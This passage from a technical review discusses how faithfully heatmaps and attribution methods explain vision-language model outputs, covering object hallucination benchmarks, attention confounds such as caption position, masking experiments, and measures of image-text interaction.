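Background scenery can also raise the score for an absent object, as a railway track does for "locomotive". Agarwal and colleagues measured how often this happens by looking at pictures that CLIP had misclassified. The predicted class is not the one in the picture, so each error is in effect a query about an absent object. They made a map for the predicted class and compared it with outlines of the foreground and background. If the map overlapped more with the foreground, they used GPT-4o to judge from the names of the true and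 predicted classes whether the two were easy to confuse, like a chimpanzee and a siamang.

Background caused fewer errors than is often assumed, accounting for 9.1% on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, an existing dataset built to expose reliance on background. Confusion between similar-looking classes accounted for 46.6% and 60.4%. In those cases, the region whose removal lowered the score for the absent class was mostly the real object. This supports the idea that a dog can raise the score for "sheep", at least when CLIP ranks the wrong class first. The background share may be slightly underestimated, because the foreground outlines deliberately included other objects, such as a bucket next to the animal.

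CLIP relied on the background more often when objects appeared in unusual surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 percentage points, and the share of errors that they attributed to the background rose to 15.6%. CLIP tended to label pictures with railway tracks "locomotive", "bullet train" or "freight car" whatever the object was, and it labelled a spider on a beach as a crab.

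The background's share of errors was highest when they shrank the object by extending the scene around it, ranging from 28.4% to 50.7% across 18 encoders. A smaller object plausibly supplies less evidence and the scenery more, but the measurement also becomes less reliable. At the strongest setting, the picture was eight times as large as the original. An object that had filled a 224-pixel frame would then be 28 pixels across, less than two of CLIP's 16-pixel patches. A map made of whole patches, grouped into only seven clusters, can easily extend beyond an object of that size into the background.

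## Objects that a model invents in its captions and answers

In an absent-object query, the analyst chooses a word that does not fit the picture. A generative vision-language model can also produce such a word itself, for example when it describes a kitchen and mentions a microwave that isn't there, known as a hallucinated object. A map for "microwave" explains the log-probability of that word, given the photograph and the preceding words. It might highlight a dark box that the model mistook for a microwave, or a spot that had almost no influence on the word. To study this difference, researchers first have to establish which objects are absent.

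### How researchers identify absent objects

For captions, the usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. Software searches each caption for the names of 80 kinds of object and their synonyms, and compares them with people's annotations of the photograph. It then computes two rates:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

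If a caption mentions five objects and one is absent from the image, its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is 20%, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated for $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 51.6% for detailed captions from LLaVA-1.5 and 24.8% for those from the newer Qwen3-VL.

CHAIR matches words without regard to context. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to filter out "orange" because CHAIR kept counting the colour as the fruit. CHAIR also misses any object outside its list.

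POPE, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2023, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half the questions name an object in the picture, and half name an absent one. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture. A "yes" about an absent object counts as a hallucination. The yes/no format avoids searching free text for objects, but each question suggests an object, so POPE also tests whether the model goes along with a suggestion.

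Both measures usually rely on COCO's image annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE's images in 2025 and called the corrected version RePOPE. They found that the errors were unevenly distributed across the benchmark, and that correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models. Label errors can also mislead someone who is testing heatmaps. If the labels omit a dog that is in the picture, a model that mentions the dog will seem to have hallucinated it, and a heatmap that highlights the dog will look like a failure even though both the answer and the map are right.

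Editing an object out of a photograph makes its absence more certain. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, used scenes that Wen and colleagues had edited for a study of scene descriptions. Nobody was visible in 664 of the pictures, including 102 from which an editor had removed the only person. Across 22 models, 48.8% of the captions for these pictures mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of captions written by people. The models exceeded the human rate both in the edited scenes and in scenes that had never contained anyone, so traces of editing cannot fully explain the difference.

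Many of these mentions are inferences rather than errors about what is visible, because the instructions asked for a best guess about what might be happening. A table laid for dinner, for example, suggests that someone is about to eat. The models mentioned people far more often in scenes with tableware, tools or devices than in scenes with animals or plants. A map for "someone" that highlights the plates could therefore be faithful, because the plates may be the evidence for the inference. Word matching alone cannot separate an inferred person from one the caption describes as visible.

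Madinei and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of better and worse captions, leaving the image encoders unchanged. For the 14 models not used to make the pairs, the share of captions mentioning an absent person fell from 46.4% to 10.4%. Across all 22 models, mentions of visible people fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The encoders evidently already supplied enough information to distinguish scenes with people from scenes without them, so the original problem was probably more in how the models wrote captions than in how they encoded images.

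### Whether hallucinated words draw less on the image

Models may hallucinate when they attend too little to the image. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) shows a caption in which the share of attention on the image declines from word to word, and most of the hallucinated words occur at low points along the way. This is a single example, but other researchers have found the same pattern in averages. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that real objects received more image attention than hallucinated ones in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5.

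The main finding of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, concerns how much each new word depends on the words that the model has already written. To score this dependence, they multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the loss for the chosen word, take the absolute value, average over heads and normalise each layer. In one example from Qwen2-VL, the correct word "wallpaper" depended strongly on recent words of the caption, while the hallucinated "blue" depended on them very little. Plain attention maps for the two words looked much alike.

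In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs, used CHAIR to sort the objects it mentioned into real and hallucinated, and measured how much of each word's attention went to the image. In layers 3 to 19, most attention went to text. In layers 20 to 27, the image received the most, and the averages for real and hallucinated objects did not differ systematically. Words that did not name objects gave the image little attention after the first two layers. The supplement reports the same pattern for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, although the range of layers varies.

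*When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that wrongly answered "yes" to a question when its attention to the image was highest in the layer that produced the answer. The score for "yes" had overtaken the score for "no" in earlier layers, while attention to the image was still high.

The findings of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a word can depend weakly on the preceding text while its attention to the image is normal. But Wang and colleagues disagree with those who found less image attention for hallucinated objects. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of layers, since Jiang and colleagues used layers 5 to 18. The averages also mix words from different parts of the caption, which matters a great deal.

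### Position in the caption and repetition

Attention to the image declines as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late. Together these two facts can create a difference in the averages that does not exist at any given point in the caption. In this made-up example, each cell shows the average image attention and the number of words:

| Position | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
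|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 0.30 (80 words) | 0.32 (20 words) |
| Late in the caption | 0.15 (20 words) | 0.17 (80 words) |
| All words | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Hallucinated objects get slightly more attention than real ones in each half of the caption but much less overall (an example of Simpson's paradox), because most of them come late in the caption, where attention is lower.

Zohrabi and colleagues found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 COCO photographs, using layers 5 to 18. Real objects received more attention when averaged over all positions, but at most individual positions hallucinated objects received at least as much.

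Repetition also complicates the comparison. Captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, so at any given position a hallucinated object is more likely to be a first mention. First mentions draw more on the image than later ones, which raises the average for hallucinated objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

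That agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found equal attention, although they compared plain averages in later layers, where the same confounders could hide a difference. The safest conclusion is that total attention on the image is a poor guide to whether an object is there. Comparing two maps by eye is more reliable when both words are first mentions at similar positions.

A word's position in the caption may also affect the saliency score that Zhang and colleagues use. The score averages over all the earlier words, and saliency usually decays with distance, so words near the end tend to score lower whether or not they are correct. Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing each new word's score with those of recent words.

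Their interventions are better evidence that the link to earlier text matters. Strengthening LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to its most recent words by 15% cut $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ from 48.0% to 38.4%, and adding a step that rejected candidate words with low saliency cut it to 35.6%. Since the first change increased attention to text, lack of attention to the image cannot be the only cause of hallucinations. However, doubling the attention weights while also rejecting words raised the rate to 50.2%.

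### When a detector mostly measures position

Several programs are designed to detect hallucinated words from signals inside the model, including attention. Chen and colleagues compared seven of them with a rule based only on how far into the caption an object first appears. Averaged over six models, this rule had an AUROC of 79.7, where 50 is chance. The two best detectors scored 81.3 and 81.2. One adds up a word's attention to the image, and the other adds up its attention to earlier words of the caption.

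To test whether these detectors depended on position, Chen and colleagues took objects named in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the sentences before them. This moved the word forward but also removed information, so in a second version they replaced those sentences with uninformative text. Position accounted for about 93% of the change in the image-attention score and 98% of the change in the caption-attention score. For two detectors that compare the representations of words and image patches, it accounted for 20% and 67%.

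They then asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Models normally start with the large, obvious objects and reach the difficult ones later, which is probably why position predicts hallucinations so well. With the new prompt, hallucinations appeared much earlier, and both attention detectors fell to near chance. The main comparison used only objects that appeared in both the original and the new captions, so a different mix of objects does not explain the drop.

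In some models, attention carries information beyond position. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image-attention detector scored 79.3, compared with 73.9 for position alone. The effect of the new prompt varied between models. Any claim that an attention map reveals hallucinations should therefore include a comparison with position for the same model and prompt.

Zohrabi and colleagues explicitly use position and repetition in their detector, alongside detailed attention patterns and the model's confidence. When they used the detector to clean up LLaVA-1.5's captions, the average $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ was 19.4%. It rose to 36.1% without position and repetition, but only to 22.0% without the detailed attention patterns. This detector could well lose accuracy too if a prompt changed the usual order of objects.

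### Masking the attended region

The amount of attention a region receives does not establish whether it affected the output. Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, concluded that a small number of highly attended image tokens are the main cause of object hallucination. Wang and colleagues examined this for individual words. For each hallucinated object, they masked the patches of the photograph with the highest average attention in layers 20 to 27 and had the model write a new description.

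In tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 photographs, the hallucinated object disappeared from the caption after masking in about two-thirds of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to visual uncertainty, because the masked regions were often blurred or ambiguous. One "handbag" came from folds and shadows in clothing, and one "bicycle" from distant grass. In the remaining third, the object stayed in the caption and attention moved to another part of the picture. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to a contextual prior, meaning that the scene and the preceding words make the object likely, as a kitchen does for a microwave.

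If visual uncertainty is the cause, the attention map for the word is useful because it correctly highlights the folds of clothing that the model mistook for a handbag. If the cause is a contextual prior, the map shows where attention went, but the word did not depend on that place. The two maps can look equally convincing. Attention weights add up to one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to attend to some part of the image before it names an object, even when it does not need to.

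*Two Causes, Not One (2025)* directly changes a model's attention. Strengthening attention to the regions that already had the most made the model more likely to say that an object was present, while strengthening attention elsewhere made it more likely to say that the object was absent. Attended regions can therefore influence an answer, but the result does not show how often they cause a particular hallucination.

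One reason to be careful with the 2-to-1 ratio is that Wang and colleagues do not compare their masks with random ones of the same size. Another is that they let the model rewrite the whole caption, so a small change early on can lead to different sentences later. In the handbag example, the new caption also mentions two parked cars instead of one. "Handbag" may have disappeared partly because the caption never reached the point where the model would have mentioned it. A more direct test would keep the preceding words fixed and measure the fall in the log-probability of "handbag".

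Hallucination rates also suggest that the rewritten captions have new problems. Masking the attended regions of every word flagged as hallucinated lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ from 20.4% to 13.9%. If two-thirds of the hallucinated objects had disappeared and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. The detector missed about a fifth of the hallucinated objects, which raises the expected rate to about 11%. New hallucinations or the loss of some real objects could explain the remaining gap between 11% and 13.9%.

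If the model still mentions a microwave after a region is masked, the result is also ambiguous. The model might not need the picture to produce the word, or several regions might each suggest a microwave, so that masking one leaves the others. The same redundancy makes either of two dogs look unimportant in a deletion test. A shift of attention to other regions is consistent with both explanations.

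### Decoding the attended patches

Wang and colleagues also tried to find out what the attended patches represented. They used the logit lens, which takes the part of a language model that normally predicts the next word and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer. If $h_j$ is the vector for image patch $j$ and $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, the result is a probability for every word or piece of a word:

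$$p_j=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_j)$$

When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the patches it attended to most decoded to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For hallucinated objects, the decoded word usually did not match the object named. The region the model attended to when it wrote a false "handbag" decoded to "bottle", and the region for a false "bicycle" decoded to "truck" or "motor". For objects that survived masking, the decoded word often described what was really there. The region for "microwave" decoded to "vent", and the region for a false "chair" decoded to "lamp".

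A bright spot on a kitchen wall in a heatmap could mean that the model mistook a vent for a microwave, or that it represented the vent correctly and wrote "microwave" anyway. The heatmap alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but decoding the word "vent" from that patch with the logit lens favours the second. The evidence would be stronger combined with the masking result, because the logit lens shows what information can be read from a patch, and the model may not have used that information when it chose the word.

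Comparing the written and decoded words detected invented objects with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.80 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so about one in five of the flagged words named an object that was really in the image. According to the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths*, precision and recall were lower on Qwen2-VL-7B (0.69 and 0.71) because its patches decoded to meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. A mismatch in such a model may reflect the limits of the logit lens more than the absence of the object. Some models also direct a lot of attention to uninformative patches, known as attention sinks, and decoding those does not help to explain the word.

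### How AnswerMap questions strips of the image

*AnswerMap* avoids attention altogether by asking the model a yes/no question about each of eight rows and eight columns, shown as separate strips. The model's scores for the two answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, give a probability for each strip, and multiplying the probabilities for row $i$ and column $j$ gives the map:

$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},\qquad M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

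Testing each strip by itself takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for an occlusion map on the same grid. Occlusion measures whether the model needs a cell when it can see the rest of the picture, while each strip measures whether that part of the picture is enough alone. Two dogs can therefore both show up, even though covering either one would change little.

Multiplying row probabilities by column probabilities creates a different problem when two objects match the query. Suppose there are dogs in row 2, column 3 and in row 6, column 7, and the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for each strip that contains a dog and 0.1 for the others. The two cells with dogs score 0.81, but so do the empty cells in row 2, column 7 and row 6, column 3, which gives the map two false peaks as high as the real ones.

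*AnswerMap* also combines maps from grids of different sizes, such as three by three and five by five. This sharpens a single region but does not remove the false peaks, because the combined map is still one row profile multiplied by one column profile. A simple check is to show the model only one bright cell at a time, with some of its surroundings, and repeat the question. For two dogs, this adds only four queries.

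### The two tests of AnswerMap

The first test asks the model to point to the object that a phrase describes, and measures how highly the map ranks that point. On 800 photographs from RefCOCOg, a dataset of such phrases, the results for Qwen3-VL-4B were as follows. The score is the chance that the map ranks the cell with the point above a random cell:

| Map | Agreement with the model's point |
|---|---|
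| AnswerMap, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 grids | 0.853 |
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 grid | 0.824 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.656 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 |
| Random map | 0.486 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 |

Attention did worse than chance, which *AnswerMap* attributes to attention sinks. AnswerMap scored exactly 0.500 when the strips came from a blank picture and 0.475 when they came from a different photograph, so the wording of the query does not reveal where the object is.

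This test favours maps that locate objects well, and the strip questions are almost direct requests for the object's location. But a model can locate a truck and still base its original answer on something else. The map explains the answers to 16 new questions about parts of the picture, rather than the answer the user wanted to understand. *AnswerMap* describes reliance on the image as "guaranteed by construction", but this is true only of locations computed from the map.

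The second test is the deletion test described earlier, which connects the map to the original answer. On TextVQA, it changed 53% of correct answers for AnswerMap, 49% for occlusion and 19% for the best attention layer. AnswerMap and occlusion had nearly the same results on the other models, so the stronger argument for AnswerMap is that it uses a quarter as many queries.

### Why hallucinated answers are more fragile

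*AnswerMap* repeated the deletion test on POPE, where Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, 223 of them about absent objects. The table shows how often deleting a region changed a "yes":

| The "yes" was about | Map's region deleted | Random region deleted |
|---|---|---|
| An object in the picture | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| An absent object | 69.5% | 11.2% |

Whether deleting the highlighted region changes an answer depends on the model's initial confidence as well as on how much the deletion affects it, so hallucinated answers can change more often than correct ones without depending more on the region. Suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 4 when the object is present and by 1 when it is absent, and the deletion lowers both differences by 2. The model still answers "yes" for the real object, with a probability of 0.88, but its probability of "yes" for the absent one falls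 from 0.73 to 0.27, and the answer changes to "no".

Random deletion changed hallucinated answers eight times as often as correct ones, which supports this explanation, since that would happen if many hallucinated answers had only a small lead. Correct answers may also survive deletion because part of the object is still visible or the picture contains another one. Recording how much the difference between the two scores changes, as well as whether the answer changes, would let researchers compare the evidence lost.

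The highlighted region still affects hallucinated answers. Deleting it changed more of them than random deletion did, by 58 percentage points, so general damage to the image explains only a small part of the effect. This makes it more plausible that the region itself caused many of the disappearances in Wang and colleagues' masking experiment. About two-thirds disappeared there, which is close to 69.5%, but the models, tasks and masks differ too much for the match to mean much.

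*AnswerMap* also uses the highest value in the map to separate correct from hallucinated "yes" answers, with an AUROC of 0.833. It explains this by saying that a hallucinated object "has nowhere to peak". That is hard to reconcile with the deletion results, because removing a region that the answer did not depend on should not have changed the answer so often. A lower peak more likely means that a region resembles the object, but not enough for a confident "yes" when the model is given the strip alone.

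Label errors could affect these figures because the group of hallucinated answers is small. POPE has about 4,500 questions on objects labeled absent. If only 1% of those labels were wrong and the model answered "yes" in each case, 45 of the 223 hallucinated answers would be correct. Repeating the test with RePOPE's labels would show how much label errors change the figures.

About 30% of the hallucinated answers stayed "yes" after the deletion. In these cases, the map may have missed the region that mattered, another part of the image may have supplied the same evidence, or the question alone may have been enough to produce a "yes".

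## Telling image evidence from text evidence

Software will draw a map over the image even if the question or other text in the prompt was enough to produce the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, asked models which cartoon character was on a clock, and put the false caption "This is an image where there is SpongeBob on the clock" before the question. A model that answers "SpongeBob" may have copied the name from the caption. A map for that answer could still highlight the clock, because the question is about it, and a viewer would probably conclude that the model had misread the picture.

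### Answering with little or no image

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured how accuracy falls as the image disappears. They tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and on A-OKVQA, whose multiple-choice questions also require general knowledge. These are the lowest and highest accuracies among the seven:

| Picture | POPE | A-OKVQA |
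|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| 50% blacked out | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| 75% blacked out | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| No image | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.51 |

Guessing gives 0.50 on POPE, so the questions alone help little there. The accuracy that remains when three quarters of the picture is black must come mostly from the visible quarter. On A-OKVQA, guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the models answered many questions from the text alone. Even on POPE, a model that answers "no" whenever it has no image scores 0.50, and its correct "no" answers are the same with and without the picture.

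Removing image tokens reduced accuracy much less than blacking out pixels. When Lan and colleagues randomly dropped 75% of the tokens after the image encoder, the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4B Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%. Blacking out 75% of the pixels lowered both models' accuracy by 18 percentage points. Lan and colleagues point out that the encoder has already mixed information between patches by the time the tokens reach the language model, so each remaining token can carry some of the information from the missing ones.

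Lan and colleagues also edited POPE pictures that contained the object. When they blacked out the object's exact outline, the models still answered "yes" to 67–94% of the questions. Covering the whole box around the object lowered this to 44–84%. They attribute much of the remaining "yes" rate to the surrounding scene, but blacking out the exact outline also preserves the object's shape. They got stronger evidence by replacing the object with an unrelated one, after which the models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. The models showed little bias towards either answer without an image, so the rest of the picture must have pushed them towards "yes". A faithful map for such an answer would highlight the surroundings.

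Models can answer many questions in other benchmarks without the image too. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and reports an average ratio of 70% to 80% for four commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Lucky guesses explain only part of this, since a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses among four options without it would have a ratio of 31%. *MMGist* (2026) found text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. But on the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without the image. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a model relies on text for the specific questions they use.

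### A wrong caption in the prompt

Zhao, Shah and colleagues ran their main experiments on five open models that had been adapted for visual reasoning with reinforcement learning. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and wrote a caption that supported it. Accuracy fell substantially, and they conclude that most failures came from models treating the caption as true.

The controls show that the caption's content caused the drop in accuracy. The uninformative caption "This is an image." hardly changed accuracy, and a correct caption raised it. A disclaimer that the caption could be wrong recovered part of the loss from false captions but also reduced the benefit of correct ones. The models seem to have responded to the wording without reliably comparing the caption with the picture.

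A further experiment gives figures for how far a caption can move a model's attention to the wrong place. The models had to draw a box around the object that a phrase described, after reading a sentence that put an object on the opposite side of the image. The test used 9,602 phrases. Here are five of the seven models:

| Model | Box moved in the false direction | Relative loss of overlap with the right box |
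|---|---|---|
| SenseNova | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34% | 6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 56% | 20% |
| SpaceR | 57% | 39% |
| Video-R1 | 70% | 52% |

The middle column counts any shift in the false direction, however small. Random shifts would be in that direction about half the time, so the figures for SenseNova and Qwen2.5-VL are not evidence that either model followed the caption. The loss of overlap is more informative and leaves little doubt that the caption misled SpaceR and Video-R1.

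Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted false captions better. They often detected the conflict but sometimes reinterpreted the picture to fit the caption, for example by treating a cooler as a "bucket" because the caption mentioned one. A map for "bucket" that highlights the cooler could then be faithful, since the model may have needed the cooler to produce the word, even if the caption made the word likely. The map can't show the caption's effect, but removing the caption and recomputing the probability of "bucket" would reveal it.

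### Finding the words that need a map

The simplest check for a generated text is to blank the whole image, keep the words fixed, and recompute each word's probability. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this check in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* when evaluating EAGLE, a method that searches for small image regions that raise or lower a word's probability. They call a token sensitive if masking the whole image changes its logit by more than 0.2. Their formulas use probabilities, so the threshold probably refers to those. A word at 0.90 would then count as sensitive if it fell below 0.70.

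Only words that are sensitive to the image are worth mapping, because a map divides the image's influence among patches, and the image has little influence on other words. Suppose the "of" in "a group of people" has a probability of 0.98 with the image and 0.97 without it. If the attribution method satisfies completeness and uses a blank baseline, the patch scores add up to the difference, 0.01. Rescaling the map to its own maximum would make some patches look important even though the image barely changed the word's probability.

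Including insensitive words also makes the differences between methods look smaller. On captions from LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE's deletion area was better than the best competing method's by 0.06 over all words and by 0.10 over sensitive words. The gap in insertion area grew from 0.07 to 0.12. This would be expected if every method's curve is nearly flat for words that hardly depend on the image.

A fixed threshold of 0.2 misses some real effects. If the image raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.10, the word becomes a hundred times as likely but still doesn't count as sensitive. Recording the change in log-probability as well would catch this case.

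Comparing only the full image with a blank one can also miss regions that cancel out. Chen, Guo and colleagues warn that a word's probability may rise and then fall as more of the image appears. They therefore add regions in the order of EAGLE's ranking and compute

$$I_t=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\Big(p_t(r)-\min_j p_t(j)\Big)$$

where $p_t(r)$ is the probability of word $t$ with the first $r$ of $n$ regions visible. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.50 on a blank image and then 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 as four regions appear. The full and blank images give the same probability, but $I_t$ is 1.0, compared with zero for a word that stays at 0.50 throughout. One region evidently supports the word and others count against it, so a map with positive and negative values would be useful.

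Keeping the earlier words fixed creates another problem, because those words can carry information from the image. In one of EAGLE's examples, a caption describes a cat "perched on a banana tree with green bananas", and the model writes "perched" as "per" and "ched". Once it has written "per", it may not need the image to continue with "ched", and "bananas" may be easy to predict after "banana tree". Such words can fail the sensitivity check even though the information originally came from the image. In these cases, it makes sense to map the first piece of the word or the earlier mention of the object.

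Removing the image can also disturb the model for reasons other than missing evidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tested LLaVA and Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from, on the same text-only benchmarks without any images. LLaVA answered only 39.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for Vicuna. A model trained with images may therefore do worse without one even when the question doesn't require it.

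The method of blanking the image also affects the result. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a possible answer, the 32B Qwen3-VL model never chose it without an image, but chose it for 81% of the questions when the picture was 75% noise. A cautious analyst would try several blanks, such as plain grey, heavy blur and an unrelated photograph, and treat a word as dependent on the image only if they all give the same result.

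A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it was present and relied on the text when it was not. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers under these two conditions but treats the result only as a proxy, because we cannot observe directly which evidence the model used.

### Why removing only the image misleads

A model's ability to fall back on the text undermines the deletion test. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) describes a model that is certain of its answer and can reach it from either the image or the text. Removing the image patches, starting with the highest-ranked, leaves its confidence at 1.0 throughout. The area under the deletion curve is therefore 1.0, the worst possible score. Because the text alone is enough, the area under the insertion curve is also 1.0, which is the best possible score on that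 test. A map that ranks the image evidence perfectly gets the same two scores as a random map.

This is the same redundancy as with two dogs in one photograph, except that the second source is in the text. The perfect map and the random one tie on the test. The tie misleads when people read the poor deletion score as a fault in the map, or average many such ties with results from questions that do depend on the image.

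Ky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They use a human-drawn box around the racket as the ideal map, and removing the boxed region hardly changes the model's confidence. They attribute this to redundant text. But the model might recognise a tennis match from the court and the player's pose, in which case the box is plausible but not faithful. Removing the racket alone cannot show whether the model relied on the rest of the picture or on the question.

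### Removing image and text together

To find out how the two sources combine, one can measure the output $S$ four times and calculate the interaction:

$$\Delta=S(\text{both removed})-S(\text{image removed})-S(\text{text removed})+S(\text{intact})$$

If the effects of the image and the text simply add up, $\Delta$ is zero. The made-up examples below give the probability of the original answer, except in the last row, which gives the probability of the right answer among four options:

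| Case | Intact | Image removed | Text removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Either is enough | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Only the image matters | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A caption contradicts the image | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

A question such as "Is there a dog?" belongs in the top row, synergy, if the "text removed" is the word "dog", because the model needs the word to specify the object and the picture to show whether it is there. If the prompt also contains a true caption mentioning the dog, and the analyst removes only that caption, the case belongs in the second row, redundancy.

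A negative interaction can mean that the two inputs are redundant, but *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, notes that it can also mean that one input suppresses the other's effect. The false caption in the last row suppresses the image's effect, cutting the output for the right answer from 0.90 to 0.40. Reporting all four outputs helps because the interaction alone does not show whether a caption repeats the picture or contradicts it.

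The measured interaction between image and text also depends on the output scale. Suppose the output probability is 0.50 without either source, and each source adds 3 to its log-odds. One source gives a probability of 0.953 and both give 0.998. The interaction is zero in log-odds, because the two contributions simply add, but −0.41 in probability, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Both results are correct, but someone who reads only the second might think that the model treats the sources as interchangeable.

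An earlier method, MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), instead splits the credit between image and text. It calculates Shapley values for the image patches and the words, adds up their absolute sizes for each source, and reports each source's share of the total. This helps identify models that rely almost entirely on text, but the shares do not show whether the sources depend on each other. In the first row of the table, whichever source is added second contributes 0.45, while in the second row, whichever is added first does. Averaging over the two orders gives the image and the text 0.225 each in both cases, or half the credit. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses this two-way split to set the total brightness of its image and text maps, so the maps would have the same balance whether the model needed both sources or either one alone would do.

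*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) separates the interaction between image and text from the effect of each alone. Applied to the probabilities in the table, its formula gives 0 for the image, 0 for the text and +0.45 for their interaction when both are needed. When either is enough, the image and the text each get +0.45 and the interaction gets −0.45. The paper also warns that shares based on absolute values hide negative effects and cancellation, which applies to MM-SHAP too.

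Some models combine their inputs very little. *InfMasking* (2026) uses InterSHAP to measure the share of a model's behaviour that comes from interactions between its inputs. For ordinary classifiers trained on two image-text datasets, the share was 0.25% on one and 3.81% on the other. A new training method raised these to 8.91% and 6.73%. For models like these, separate maps of the image and the text may miss little.

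A rougher version needs only answers, so it also works for commercial models that do not provide probabilities. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares the model's answer when given both image and text with its answers when given each alone. If only one of the single-input answers matches, the method attributes the answer to that input. If both match, either input was enough, and if neither matches, the model needed both. Answers to yes/no questions can easily match by chance, so the method is more reliable when there are many possible answers.

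### Scoring maps by interaction

Ky and colleagues use the interaction to score attribution methods, and call the score synergistic faithfulness. Each method ranks the image patches and the words of the question. The test removes the top-ranked share of each, calculates the interaction, and repeats this with larger shares until nothing is left. It then runs in reverse, starting from a blurred picture and a masked question and restoring the top-ranked patches and words, and averages all the results.

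One study tested eight attribution methods and a random map on versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. The questions came from RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, and from CVBench and MMStar, two broader tests of visual understanding. The study first ranked the methods by ordinary insertion and deletion tests, once for the image and once for the text. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of −0.06, where 1 means identical order and −1 reversed order.

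Ky and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary tests are broken. However, ranking patches and ranking words are different tasks, so a method could be good at one and bad at the other. The methods' scores also differed little in some cases. For Qwen2.5-VL, the difference between the insertion and deletion areas for the image was between −0.005 and 0.008 for every method on every dataset, and the random map was in the same range. Such flat results could come from redundant text, a blur that leaves the evidence visible, or a map that does not line up with the patches. InternVL did respond to the images on the same questions. On RePOPE, its difference was 0.21 for attention rollout and almost zero for the random map.

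These are the synergistic faithfulness scores for the best methods, the methods built for vision-language models, and the random map:

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
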